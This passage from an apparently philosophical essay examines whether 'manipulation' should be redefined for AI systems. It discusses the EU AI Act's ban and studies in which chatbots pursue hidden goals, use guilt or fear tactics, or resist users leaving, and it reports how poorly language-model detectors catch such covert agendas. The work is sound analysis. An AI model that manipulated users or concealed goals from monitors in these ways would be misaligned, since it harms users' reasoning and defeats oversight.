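Thomasson uses the concept of death to show why a change like this needs care. Doctors used to treat a person as dead once breathing and circulation had stopped. Ventilators made that test unreliable, which was a good reason to revise it. But funerals, survivors' benefits and organ donation all depend on when someone counts as dead. Bernard Gert and his co-authors criticised doctors who wanted to redefine death to remove organs sooner, for considering only the concept's medical uses. They concluded that people should almost never redefine a common word to change a practice. Thomasson thinks this goes too far, but she agrees that anyone who changes one concept has to look at the others connected with it. "Manipulation" is connected with blame and consent, so a definition designed for recommender systems would also affect blame in quarrels and consent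 on hospital forms.

In *Conceptual affordances*, Marchiori (2025) recommends asking what else people could do with a new concept, including things its designers never wanted. She borrows an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a towel is useful to a space traveller mostly for purposes other than drying, such as sailing a raft or signalling distress. People also find unplanned uses for concepts, and some of those uses do harm.

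For example, a woman cries when her husband shouts at her, and he stops. The next time, she cries sooner, though she is not trying to achieve anything. If manipulation requires no intention, he can say that she is manipulating him and that she cries because it works. Under Baron's concept, she could answer that she wasn't trying to make him do anything. Under the explanatory concept, she would have to answer that her tears do not cloud his judgement, since anyone thinking clearly would stop shouting. That is a good answer, but a hard one to give in the middle of a quarrel. Before adopting the explanatory concept for people as well as machines, we would need to decide whether to keep an intention requirement for people, so that she could still give the simpler answer.

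## What speaks against changing the concept?

A redesigned concept can serve its purposes well and still not be a concept of manipulation. If someone asks whether an app manipulated her, and a philosopher answers using a definition published in 2022, the answer may be a good one but not address what she asked.

### Changing the subject

This complaint goes back to a dispute about Rudolf Carnap, who recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with more exact ones that would be more useful in science. He called this explication. For example, the everyday concept of a fish used to include whales. Zoologists replaced it with one that excludes them, because they could then make more generalizations about all the animals it covered. In 1963, P. F. Strawson objected that explication doesn't help with philosophical problems, because these arise from the concepts people already have. He compared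 it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

The puzzle of how a recommender without intentions could manipulate anyone illustrates Strawson's criticism of explication. If we redesign the concept so that it requires no intention, the puzzle disappears, but a person who wondered whether manipulation, as she had always understood it, requires an intention still doesn't know. *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (2017) argues that the slogan "changing the subject" is unfair to Strawson, and that philosophers' replies do not defeat his full criticism.

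Herman Cappelen gives one of those replies in his 2018 book *Fixing Language*. He holds that people can keep discussing the same topic while the meanings of their words shift. For example, astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet in 2006. If one astronomer said in 2005 that Earth is the only planet with people on it, and another says so today, most of us would report that they said the same thing. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, thinks that Cappelen's reply works against critics who rely on ordinary judgements like this one, but fails against another version of the objection.

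Manipulation without intention does seem to be the same topic by ordinary judgements. When Baron told Wood that advertisers, not advertising, manipulate people, she treated him as wrong about manipulation, not as talking about something else. And if English speakers have never settled whether manipulation requires an intention, the subject is less fixed, so there is less to change.

Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, finds debates about whether conceptual engineering is possible confusing because the participants start from such different places. Her earlier test was that a new concept may keep an old name if it keeps the old concept's central functions. The explanatory concept of manipulation that Pepp and her co-authors propose gives a mixed result on this test, because it is good for preventing harm but poor for assigning blame. Suppose a user asks a friend who works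 for a companion app whether its chatbot was manipulating her when it begged her to stay. "Yes, it learned to do that because it keeps people online" answers her question if she wants to know how far to trust the chatbot's next message, but the "yes" misleads her if she wants to know whether anyone at the company planned it.

McPherson and Plunkett (2024) describe the general worry about changing a concept as one about an objectionable "break" in topic. Such a break does more damage when nobody can ask the speaker what he meant, as a friend could in conversation. A company may have promised in last year's advertisements that its chatbot would never manipulate anyone. If the word then comes to cover influence that nobody planned, the company has broken its promise without changing the chatbot. Its customers could reply that they never cared whether anyone planned the influence, but then they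 had understood the promise in the new way from the start.

Ibo van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, allows that giving a concept a new function could count as changing the subject, but he does not think this discredits the project if we judge concepts by what they do for us. That is a good answer for someone deciding which apps to restrict, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to understand the concept we already have, which is the kind of person Strawson had in mind.

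### One word for schemers and software

A definition that covers both Irving and a video recommender leaves out a difference that matters when deciding how to respond. Irving might be ashamed if Tonya reproaches him, but a recommender can't be shamed, so reproaching it is pointless. The opposite mistake, excusing a person who deserves reproach, may be worse. If everyone agrees that supermarkets and video feeds manipulate people all day long, Irving can tell Tonya that his sulking is nothing special, and her accusation loses some of its force even though he deserves it.

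Something similar has happened to the word "agent". According to IVADO (2026), a Montreal research consortium, AI researchers often call systems agents without implying that they have an inner life or much moral responsibility, whereas philosophers typically mean members of a moral and political community. People often switch between these senses in public discussion, and sometimes in scientific discussion too. Someone who reads that an "agent" deleted a customer's files may then wonder whether to blame it.

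Jeroen Hopster and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, use the term "conceptual misalignment" for cases in which an old concept seems to fit a new technology but has implications that people would reject on reflection. Their example comes from Joanna Bryson, who warns that treating robots as human-like would upset our moral system and "could seriously disrupt our ability to govern, as well as our economy". On one reading, she fears that we will too easily come to think we owe robots moral concern. Misalignment is hard to notice because people can keep using the old concept without difficulty. The sentence "the app manipulated me" sounds normal, so people don't stop to ask whether the reproach it usually carries makes sense.

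A defender of the broader concept can reply that people already cope with broad words. Both a mushroom and a murderer can poison someone, and people don't blame the mushroom or think better of the murderer because the same word covers both. But everyone knows that mushrooms don't plan anything, and people are much less sure about chatbots, especially one that has just begged them not to leave. So the reply works well for recommender systems but less well for companion chatbots, because a careful speaker who said that a companion chatbot had manipulated someone would also have to say whether anyone had planned it.

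### The company behind the algorithm

Naming the algorithm as the manipulator might also benefit the people who own it. A company that blamed its algorithm could keep quiet about the bonuses it pays staff for raising watch time. Inês Hipólito (2026), a philosopher at Macquarie University, has a related worry about the label "agentic AI", which she thinks obscures the institutional incentives and human choices behind a system. She holds that authority stays with the people and institutions that have the power to act, correct and justify. She would set aside the debate about machine intelligence and concentrate on accountability: who has to give reasons, who oversees the system, and how people can get redress.

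Pepp and her co-authors expect their concept to have the opposite effect. In their Cardiff University article, they use it to shift attention from what particular engineers intended to the precautions companies should take.

Companies should test dangerous products whatever we call them, but the concept of manipulation helps describe the danger. A company that checks its recommender only for illegal videos won't know whether the recommender keeps people watching by clouding their judgement. Baron's concept can also shield a company, perhaps more effectively, because outsiders seldom know what its staff intended.

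Checks before release cannot settle whether a machine will meet the explanatory condition, because the condition depends on why the machine does what it does. Suppose a company releases a recommender that learns only from its users. On the first day, it has learned nothing from them, so it cannot be showing a video because that video clouds people's judgement. Before release, the company can examine only what it plans to reward. If it plans to reward minutes watched, and knows that tired people watch for longer, it has good reason to expect trouble. But the recommender may start to meet the condition weeks later, so the company would have to keep checking for as long as the recommender keeps learning.

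### From "agent" to "manipulator"

Philosophers have argued about whether to call machines agents for longer than they have argued about whether to call them manipulators. Eloïse Soulier's 2026 paper *Should we speak of machine agency? A case against conceptual extension* is a recent contribution to the debate about agency. Soulier studies how our choice of concepts shapes the digital world and whether we can do anything about it, according to the University of Hamburg's page *Eloïse Soulier*. A case against extending the concept of agency may also count against extending the concept of manipulation, depending on the reasons it gives.

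The explanatory concept does not require a manipulator to be an agent, so it is unaffected by the objection that machines lack something every agent has, such as the ability to answer for its actions. Sweets that stay beside shop tills because tired parents buy them meet the concept's central condition, although sweets are not agents. The objection would affect only the claim that machines manipulate people in Baron's sense.

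The critic may object that calling a machine an agent leads people to overlook its makers. This worry is stronger for "manipulator", which, unlike "agent", is an accusation. But computer scientists chose to call their programs agents and could choose another term. Users who complain that an app manipulated them did not get the word from a technical vocabulary, and it would be much harder to persuade them to stop using it. Describing their complaint as an extension of the concept also assumes that the existing concept excludes machines, which is false if Wood's or Barnhill's definition of manipulation is correct.

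### Repair or adaptation?

The word "ameliorative" suggests that something was wrong with the old concept. In *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, Hopster and Löhr argue that philosophers who revise concepts in response to technology usually want a concept to keep doing what it did before, although circumstances have changed. Hopster and Löhr call this adaptation, and it does not imply that the old concept was defective.

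Technology can challenge our concepts in several ways. Sometimes we lack a concept for something it makes possible. Hopster and colleagues point out that giving birth involves two living beings, whereas taking a baby out of an artificial womb would involve only one, so we might want a new concept for the latter. Sometimes two conflicting concepts seem to apply, as when a social robot seems both alive and lifeless. People can disagree about which of these problems a case presents, as they would with manipulation. Someone who thinks manipulators need minds will say we have no word for what the recommender does. Someone else may hesitate between saying that it manipulated a teenager and saying that it malfunctioned.

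The proposal by Pepp and her co-authors is better described as adapting the concept, at least if the concept is there to protect people. When most manipulative influence came from people who wanted something, a definition that required an intention missed little of it. The same definition now misses a great deal, because software that learns by trial and error exerts such influence without anyone intending it. Dropping the requirement lets the concept go on protecting people as it did before. The explanatory condition then excludes accidents like the mud that misled Jane, which the intention requirement used to exclude.

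However, the old concept already had problems, since philosophers could not agree on a definition even for manipulation between people. The proposal is therefore partly a repair. But the concept's role in assigning blame doesn't need to change, because Irving is as much at fault as he ever was. Adapting the concept to protect people from software might damage that role, which was working.

Hopster and colleagues accept that pressure from technology is sometimes a reason to keep a concept as it is. They think, for example, that we may do best to keep the concept of the democratic public sphere and argue about how to interpret it, even though social media have made it hard to say where that sphere is. However, Hopster and Löhr give defenders of the new concept of manipulation a better answer to the charge of changing the subject. If defenders are preserving the concept's function, they have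 some claim to be talking about the same thing.

### Who gets to change other people's concepts?

Even if a concept is good, the way people are led to adopt it can be objectionable. *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering* (Kitsik 2022) discusses the view that concepts are information in people's minds that guides what they infer and notice. On this view, we can change how people think by changing their concepts. One of Kitsik's examples is Edouard Machery's proposal that scientists stop calling traits innate. Machery thinks the everyday concept of innateness combines being typical of a species, being fixed and having a function, so scientists who find one of these tend to assume the others.

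Kitsik calls some of this work "paternalistic cognitive engineering". The engineers deliberately use assumptions about how people's minds work to shape what they believe, for their own good and without consulting them. Kitsik thinks people could reasonably feel that this violates their right to govern their own thinking when the engineers could have explained themselves openly instead. For example, a government that wants more people to vote could nudge them to the polls, or it could set aside three days before the election for public debate. The debate would cost more and might work less well, but it would leave people in control. Kitsik treats this objection as one reason against such engineering, which other reasons may outweigh. For instance, a court might be right to keep a defendant's past crimes from the jurors, even if they could reasonably resent it.

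Conceptual engineering could itself be manipulative. Imagine a charity that wants people to be warier of their phones. It discovers that readers who see the word "manipulate" picture a schemer and put the phone down. The charity knows there is often no schemer, but it persuades journalists and television writers to use the word for every app that keeps people up late, without telling anyone why. Susser and his co-authors would probably call this manipulation, because the charity secretly exploits a weakness in how people think. Klenk would agree, since the charity chose the word for its effect and not to show anyone a reason. The case also meets the explanatory condition, since the word is in the newspapers partly because it makes people believe in a schemer who may not exist.

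Conceptual engineering can also be paternalistic without being manipulative. Kitsik does not think the trouble with paternalism is that it bypasses reasoning. She discusses Neil Levy's argument that a doctor who tells a patient that 99 per cent survive an operation is implicitly recommending it, and that a doctor's recommendation is a good reason to have it. She replies that the patient could still reasonably object to how much control the doctor took. Suppose the charity had got journalists to use the word only for apps that cloud people's judgement, and to add each time that this can happen without anyone planning it. Readers would then become warier for a good reason, but nobody would have asked them whether they wanted a new concept.

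Pepp and her co-authors published their arguments, so readers can disagree with them, but if their concept caught on, most people would pick it up from others without ever seeing those arguments. This is a weak objection by itself, because people learn nearly all their words that way, including "manipulation" in its current sense. It becomes serious if reformers keep the word because it makes people angry. People react that way partly because they associate the word with scheming. Reformers who remove scheming from the definition and still count on the anger are relying on an association they themselves consider misleading.

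### Two concepts instead of one

One compromise is to leave the ordinary concept alone and create another beside it. Van de Poel's distinction between generic and specific concepts, which is a matter of degree, helps to explain why this might work. People use generic concepts, such as freedom, control and responsibility, in many settings and for many purposes. A specific concept has a definite purpose in a definite setting. Engineers, for example, speak of "closed-loop control" when a device adjusts itself in response to its own results, as a thermostat does, and they can define this without defining control in general.

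Van de Poel argues that generic concepts are very hard, perhaps impossible, to redesign. They have no single purpose that could guide the design, and changing one disturbs the others connected with it. No philosopher controls how everybody uses them, and it is unclear who would have the authority to change them. He thinks it would be undesirable even for the government of a liberal democracy to try. All of this seems true of the ordinary concept of manipulation, which people apply in quarrels, in hospitals and in politics.

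Van de Poel's model of success is brain death. Ventilators had left doctors unsure whether some patients with no brain activity were alive. In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII, who referred the question back to the medical profession. A committee at Harvard later introduced the concept of brain death, which helped doctors decide how to treat these patients and when surgeons could take organs for transplant. Other philosophers think the committee changed what "death" means. Van de Poel thinks the committee succeeded because it did not try to define life and death in general.

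A regulator could try something similar, for example by introducing the term "manipulative optimisation" for a system's influence on people when that influence tends to cloud their judgement and exists partly because it does. The regulator would have a clear purpose, preventing harm that resists correction, and some authority in its field. It would not be changing the subject, because the term is new. Irving would be as blameworthy as before, and the woman whose tears stop her husband shouting could still say that she wasn't trying to make him do anything.

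But the new term might lose its technical meaning in public use. IVADO describes how readily people slide between the technical and philosophical senses of "agent", and headline writers will shorten "manipulative optimisation" to "manipulation". Van de Poel suggests that avoiding the word "agency" altogether might make descriptions of machines less confusing. A regulator could likewise speak of "judgement-clouding optimisation", which would not sound like an accusation. But the public would then find it harder to see what the software has in common with Irving, and van de Poel thinks we need generic concepts partly because they let us notice such connections.

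Having two concepts also leaves open whether an app manipulated a user in the ordinary sense. And some influence comes from a person and a machine together. Suppose a nurse believes a hospital chatbot's false claim about a drug trial and reads it to a patient. The nurse has not schemed against anyone, so she is not a manipulator in Baron's sense, and the regulator's term covers only what the software did. The hospital has to decide whether the patient's single signature is valid, so it needs a concept that applies to the influence as a whole, including the nurse's part.

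## Which concepts of manipulation do laws and AI tests use?

Legislators and engineers have already had to choose a concept of manipulation, because they have to specify what a ban forbids or what a test counts. Their definitions are specific concepts in van de Poel's sense, each made for one purpose in one setting, so we can judge each by whether what it covers and leaves out suits its purpose.

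### The ban in the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids companies to market or use AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this leads people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

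A companion chatbot that guilt-trips a user into staying up another half hour fails the last condition, since one short night is not significant harm. If the chatbot told her that trusting her doctor more would make it feel betrayed, and she then stopped taking her heart medication, the chatbot would probably meet all the conditions.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe the Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They add that a threshold of significant harm could miss small harms to individuals that may add up to a large harm to society. Other laws cover part of this gap. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, EU rules on personal data and online platforms already strictly regulate manipulative practices in those areas. The Act's ban depends on the technique as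 well as the outcome, and the word "purposefully" makes the requirement about technique hard to interpret.

### What does "purposefully" add?

A company could intend to use a tactic, to distort people's decisions with it, or to harm them. The Act's preamble makes clear that nobody needs to have intended the harm. The words "or the effect" mean that nobody needs to have intended the distortion either. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, covered only subliminal techniques that a system used "in order to" distort behaviour.

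The remaining possibility is that "purposefully" applies to the technique. Suppose a shop manager has his chatbot tell customers that a sofa is almost sold out when the warehouse is full. He expects most of them to ignore the message, but some panic and take out loans they can't repay. He used a deceptive technique on purpose, but he did not aim at the distortion it caused. On this reading "purposefully" and "effect" don't conflict, because "purposefully" describes the technique and "effect" describes its result.

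But this reading would exempt the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings, because nobody told it to talk people out of booking flights. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban can apply even without any intention to manipulate, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains.

"Purposefully" must then mean something weaker than "according to somebody's plan". It might describe what a technique does for the system, much like the functions in Klenk's account. The chatbot's remark about the weather in New York was purposeful in this sense, because such remarks had earned it better ratings, whereas a chatbot that panics a traveller by misreading a timetable does nothing purposeful. Read this way, the word excludes accidents without requiring a mind, much like the explanatory condition that Pepp and her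 co-authors propose. However, this reading is not explicit in the Act, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding, so a court could still require a human purpose.

The Act's terms were already causing problems in 2023, when Matija Franklin and two co-authors proposed definitions for them in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. They wanted the law to protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour. The final text mentions only behaviour, so the ban covers a recommender that gives someone a taste for outrage only if it also changes what she does. They also defined an informed decision as, among other things, one free of manipulation. A regulator who used that definition would be reasoning in a circle, because he has to know whether a decision was informed to judge whether the system manipulated anyone.

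### The amendments of 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 but did not change its ban on manipulative techniques. It added bans on AI systems that "generate or manipulate" intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Here "manipulate" means altering an image, so the article now uses the word in two senses.

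The new bans deal with intention more clearly than the old one. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not release a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design makes the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Users break the rule only if they use a system for that purpose, and the European Union recitals explicitly exempt users who produce the material by accident.

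A similar rule might work well for software that learns to manipulate. If a company rewarded its companion chatbot for long conversations, a regulator would ask whether the company could have foreseen that the chatbot would learn to resist goodbyes, whether the chatbot does so repeatedly, and whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent it. The engineer at Instagram could not excuse herself by saying the risk had never occurred to her if a competent engineer would have thought of it. But manipulation is harder to detect than nudity in a picture, because an inspector can't tell from a message alone that it clouded somebody's judgement.

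No case has yet shown how an authority would interpret the old ban. It took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that nobody had announced any enforcement action under Article 5, and that responsibility for enforcing it was divided among many national authorities.

### Counting tactics

Companies that test a chatbot before release have to find manipulation before it does significant harm, and they can't ethically inflict such harm on volunteers to see whether the chatbot is capable of it. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore separate the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome. They define manipulation as influencing people by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", and say that this wrongs people even when it fails.

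They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two invented food supplements. About a third of them then read one-sided information cards. The others talked to the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. In one version, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Afterwards the participants gave their views again and could act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

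A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of the replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it did not.

Yet in the policy conversations, both versions changed people's beliefs about equally often. In the other two fields, the instructed version did better on some measures. For instance, it strengthened more people's beliefs about the funds. People changed their minds less when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned outsiders. This doesn't prove that appeals to guilt backfire, because the chatbot may have used them when someone was already resisting.

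Akbulut and colleagues include "deliberately" in their definition of manipulation, but their test does not check whether the chatbot acted deliberately. The second model counts an appeal to guilt whether the chatbot planned it, learned it from ratings or copied it from a novel. In the version with instructions, the clearest deliberate choice was the researchers' own. Ignoring the chatbot's state of mind is reasonable in a test before release, since users will see the same messages whatever produced them. But the test does ignore it, so the 8.8 per cent does not measure how often the chatbot acted deliberately.

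The results on changed beliefs also reflect more than manipulation. The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. It doesn't show how manipulation differs in effect from honest advice. The chatbot was most effective in finance, and the researchers suggest that talking to it may have helped people engage with the technical details. If so, some participants changed their minds because they were reasoning more. The researchers accordingly call this measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy.

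The results also depended on where people lived. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. This is a problem for any definition that mentions a message's tendency to cloud judgement, because the same message may have that tendency in one country and not in another. A company that tests its chatbot only on Americans therefore learns little about its effects in India.

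### Measuring changed beliefs

The central feature of manipulation in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) is a goal that the user doesn't know about and hasn't agreed to. In the paper's study, PUPPET, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked a chatbot for everyday advice. One of the available questions was "I feel lonely and like I have no one to talk to". Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, in this case that AI can provide emotional support, before the conversation and again after five to ten exchanges.

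Some participants talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as making them dependent on it, others to one with a benevolent hidden goal, and a third group to one with no hidden goal. The researchers prompted the chatbots with hidden goals to use manipulative tactics. The study therefore counts well-meant steering as manipulation, as Manne does in the case of Amélie, and treats whether it is wrong as a separate question.

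Shen and colleagues then tested detectors from earlier research, which use a language model to judge whether a conversation is manipulative, deceptive or unethical. They calculated how closely the verdicts correlated with how far each participant's rating had moved. A correlation of 1 would mean the two went together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The highest correlation, 0.137, came from a general persuasiveness score. The scores for manipulation, deception and ethics all had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

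Language models did better when Shen and colleagues had them predict the second rating directly. Four models reached correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual change, and the best was off by about 14 points on average. But this comparison favors the models because they were given each person's first rating, and someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up. The models also had to predict the direction of the change, whereas the researchers compared the detectors only with its size.

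The detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language, since a manipulative message can leave a person unmoved, as Shen and colleagues point out. A large change in someone's rating can also happen without manipulation. For example, a woman who learns that her phone company sells her location has a good reason to lower her rating of the statement that companies act in their users' interests, perhaps from 80 to 20. It is also unclear how long the changes lasted, because participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation.

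Pepp and her co-authors argued that influence is easier to judge than motive. The study supports this claim if judging influence means measuring how much people's beliefs change, which took only two ratings. It doesn't show that we can easily tell whether a change came through people's reasoning or bypassed it.

### Asking the machine for its plan

*CogManip* (2026) comes closest to testing for a state of mind. It defines manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with someone's reasoning to serve the manipulator's goals. The test put 13 language models through 1,000 situations, such as a user who wants advice about a purchase or comfort after a bad day. Before each reply, the model wrote notes that the user did not see. A language model acting as judge read the notes and the replies, then scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics.

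The test's instructions called the model "a dialogue-guiding AI", gave it a hidden target, listed the user's weaknesses and told it to write down how it would next pursue the target. A model that wrote "she trusts experts, so I will sound like one" was therefore following instructions. So the notes are better evidence of what a model can plan than of what it would plan for an ordinary user.

The instructions also forbade the models to mention the target. The fifteen tactics include hiding a goal behind apparent neutrality and seeming to share the user's aims while pursuing others. Any model that kept its target secret was likely to score on both, and both were among the three highest-scoring tactics. Another tactic, stubbornly defending a mistake after the user has exposed it, never appeared in 13,000 conversations.

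The judge was instructed to look hard for manipulation, to treat "one extra empathetic sentence" as possible manipulation, and not to give a zero lightly. Fourteen people also scored 1,680 of the conversations. After adjustment for how harshly each person marked, the correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.459. That agreement is far better than chance, but the judge and the people would often have ranked two conversations differently.

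GPT-4o played all the users, with instructions to waver 30 to 60 per cent of the time when the chatbot touched on a user's weakness. *CogManip* reports that users resisted less when manipulation scores were higher, but the researchers had partly written that result into the users' instructions. The differences between models are more informative, because every model faced the same prompts. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150, while GPT-5.4, one of the most capable models in the test, scored significantly lower. This suggests that an instruction to steer people does not determine how a model will do it.

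### Two conversations about a pension

The three designs can give different results for the same conversation. Suppose a saver asks a chatbot whether to move her pension into a new fund, and the chatbot has a hidden instruction to promote the fund. It writes in its notes that she is anxious about retirement, so it should stress growth and not mention losses. It then tells her, calmly and truthfully, that the fund has doubled in ten years, but leaves out the year the fund lost a third of its value. Her agreement that she should switch rises from 40 to 70 on a scale of 0 to 100.

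Akbulut and colleagues might find none of the eight tactics they count in this reply, but their other measure would record that she changed her mind. Shen and colleagues would record a hidden goal and a shift of 30 points. The judge in *CogManip* would have a written plan and a reply that follows it.

Now suppose the notes say only "explain the fund clearly", but the chatbot tells her that everyone her age has switched and that she owes it to her children. This annoys her, and her belief moves five points the wrong way, to 35. A search for tactics finds pressure to conform and an appeal to guilt, but a search for a plan finds none.

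The AI Act could apply to the first conversation if she switched and lost much of her pension. It would not apply to the second, because that conversation did not lead her to make a different decision. Tarsney's test of what she would endorse on reflection might also cover only the first, since the pressure in the second may not tend to change what people think or do.

When a detector finds a tactic, that is evidence that the chatbot used the kind of words that often bypass people's judgement, but this saver may have seen through them. Her change of mind is evidence of influence if people randomly assigned to another conversation changed less, but she would also have moved from 40 to 70 if she had learned that the fund's fees were low. A written plan is evidence of intent in Carroll and colleagues' functional sense if the plan guides the reply. Researchers could check this by editing the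 notes to say "mention the bad year" and seeing whether the reply changes.

To find out whether the first conversation meets the explanatory condition, researchers could tell the saver about the bad year and ask her again. If she went back to 40, the omission had probably made the difference. They would also have to find out why the chatbot leaves such things out, for example by comparing it with a copy not rewarded for sales. None of the three studies combines these steps, though all of them record useful information.

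### When manipulation is rare

A regulator enforcing a ban on manipulation has to find it among millions of ordinary conversations. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) studied how well language models could do this. They looked for "hidden intentions", their term for covert agendas in a model's replies, which they sort into ten categories. These agendas may arise by accident in training, so they are not intentions in the philosophers' sense. The categories are broad, and include excessive caution and insecure computer code as well as emotional manipulation and secret advertising.

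The researchers made small language models produce examples of each category, mixed them with an equal number of harmless replies, and asked other models to tell them apart. When GPT-4.1 knew which category to look for, it missed 12 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless replies. When it had to look for manipulation in general, it missed 20 per cent and wrongly flagged 19 per cent. The examples were deliberately obvious, so real cases would probably be harder to detect. A newer model, GPT-5.4, raised fewer false alarms but missed more cases. Some answers counted as errors may have been correct, because a reply could contain a second kind of manipulation that the researchers had not labelled.

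These error rates look tolerable as long as half the replies are manipulative. The table applies the rates for manipulation in general to 10,000 conversations, under different assumptions about how many are manipulative.

| Manipulative conversations | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 950 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,710 | 32% |
| 100 | 80 | 1,881 | 4% |
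| 10 | 8 | 1,898 | 0.4% |

If one conversation in a hundred is manipulative, 96 per cent of the detector's alarms will be false. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in a hundred harmless conversations. OpenAI's o3, a more cautious detector, wrongly flagged only 3 per cent of harmless replies but missed 52 per cent of the manipulative ones.

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans like the one in the AI Act depend on detecting manipulation, which nobody can yet do. They are right about identifying it in single conversations, but regulators can also gather evidence by asking what a company rewarded in training, reading the instructions it gave its chatbot, and testing the chatbot themselves, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps.

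Even a poor detector can help estimate how common manipulation is. With GPT-4.1's error rates, it would flag 19 per cent of the conversations from an app that never manipulates anyone. If it flags 25 per cent of another app's conversations, about 10 per cent of them are probably manipulative, because each additional percentage point of manipulation raises the share of flagged conversations by 0.61 percentage points. The regulator could use this estimate to decide which company to investigate first, though not to identify the manipulative conversations. The estimate assumes that the detector has the same error rates on both apps, which may be false. Srivastav and colleagues also trained simpler detectors on examples, and for several categories these failed almost completely when a familiar tactic appeared in a new context.
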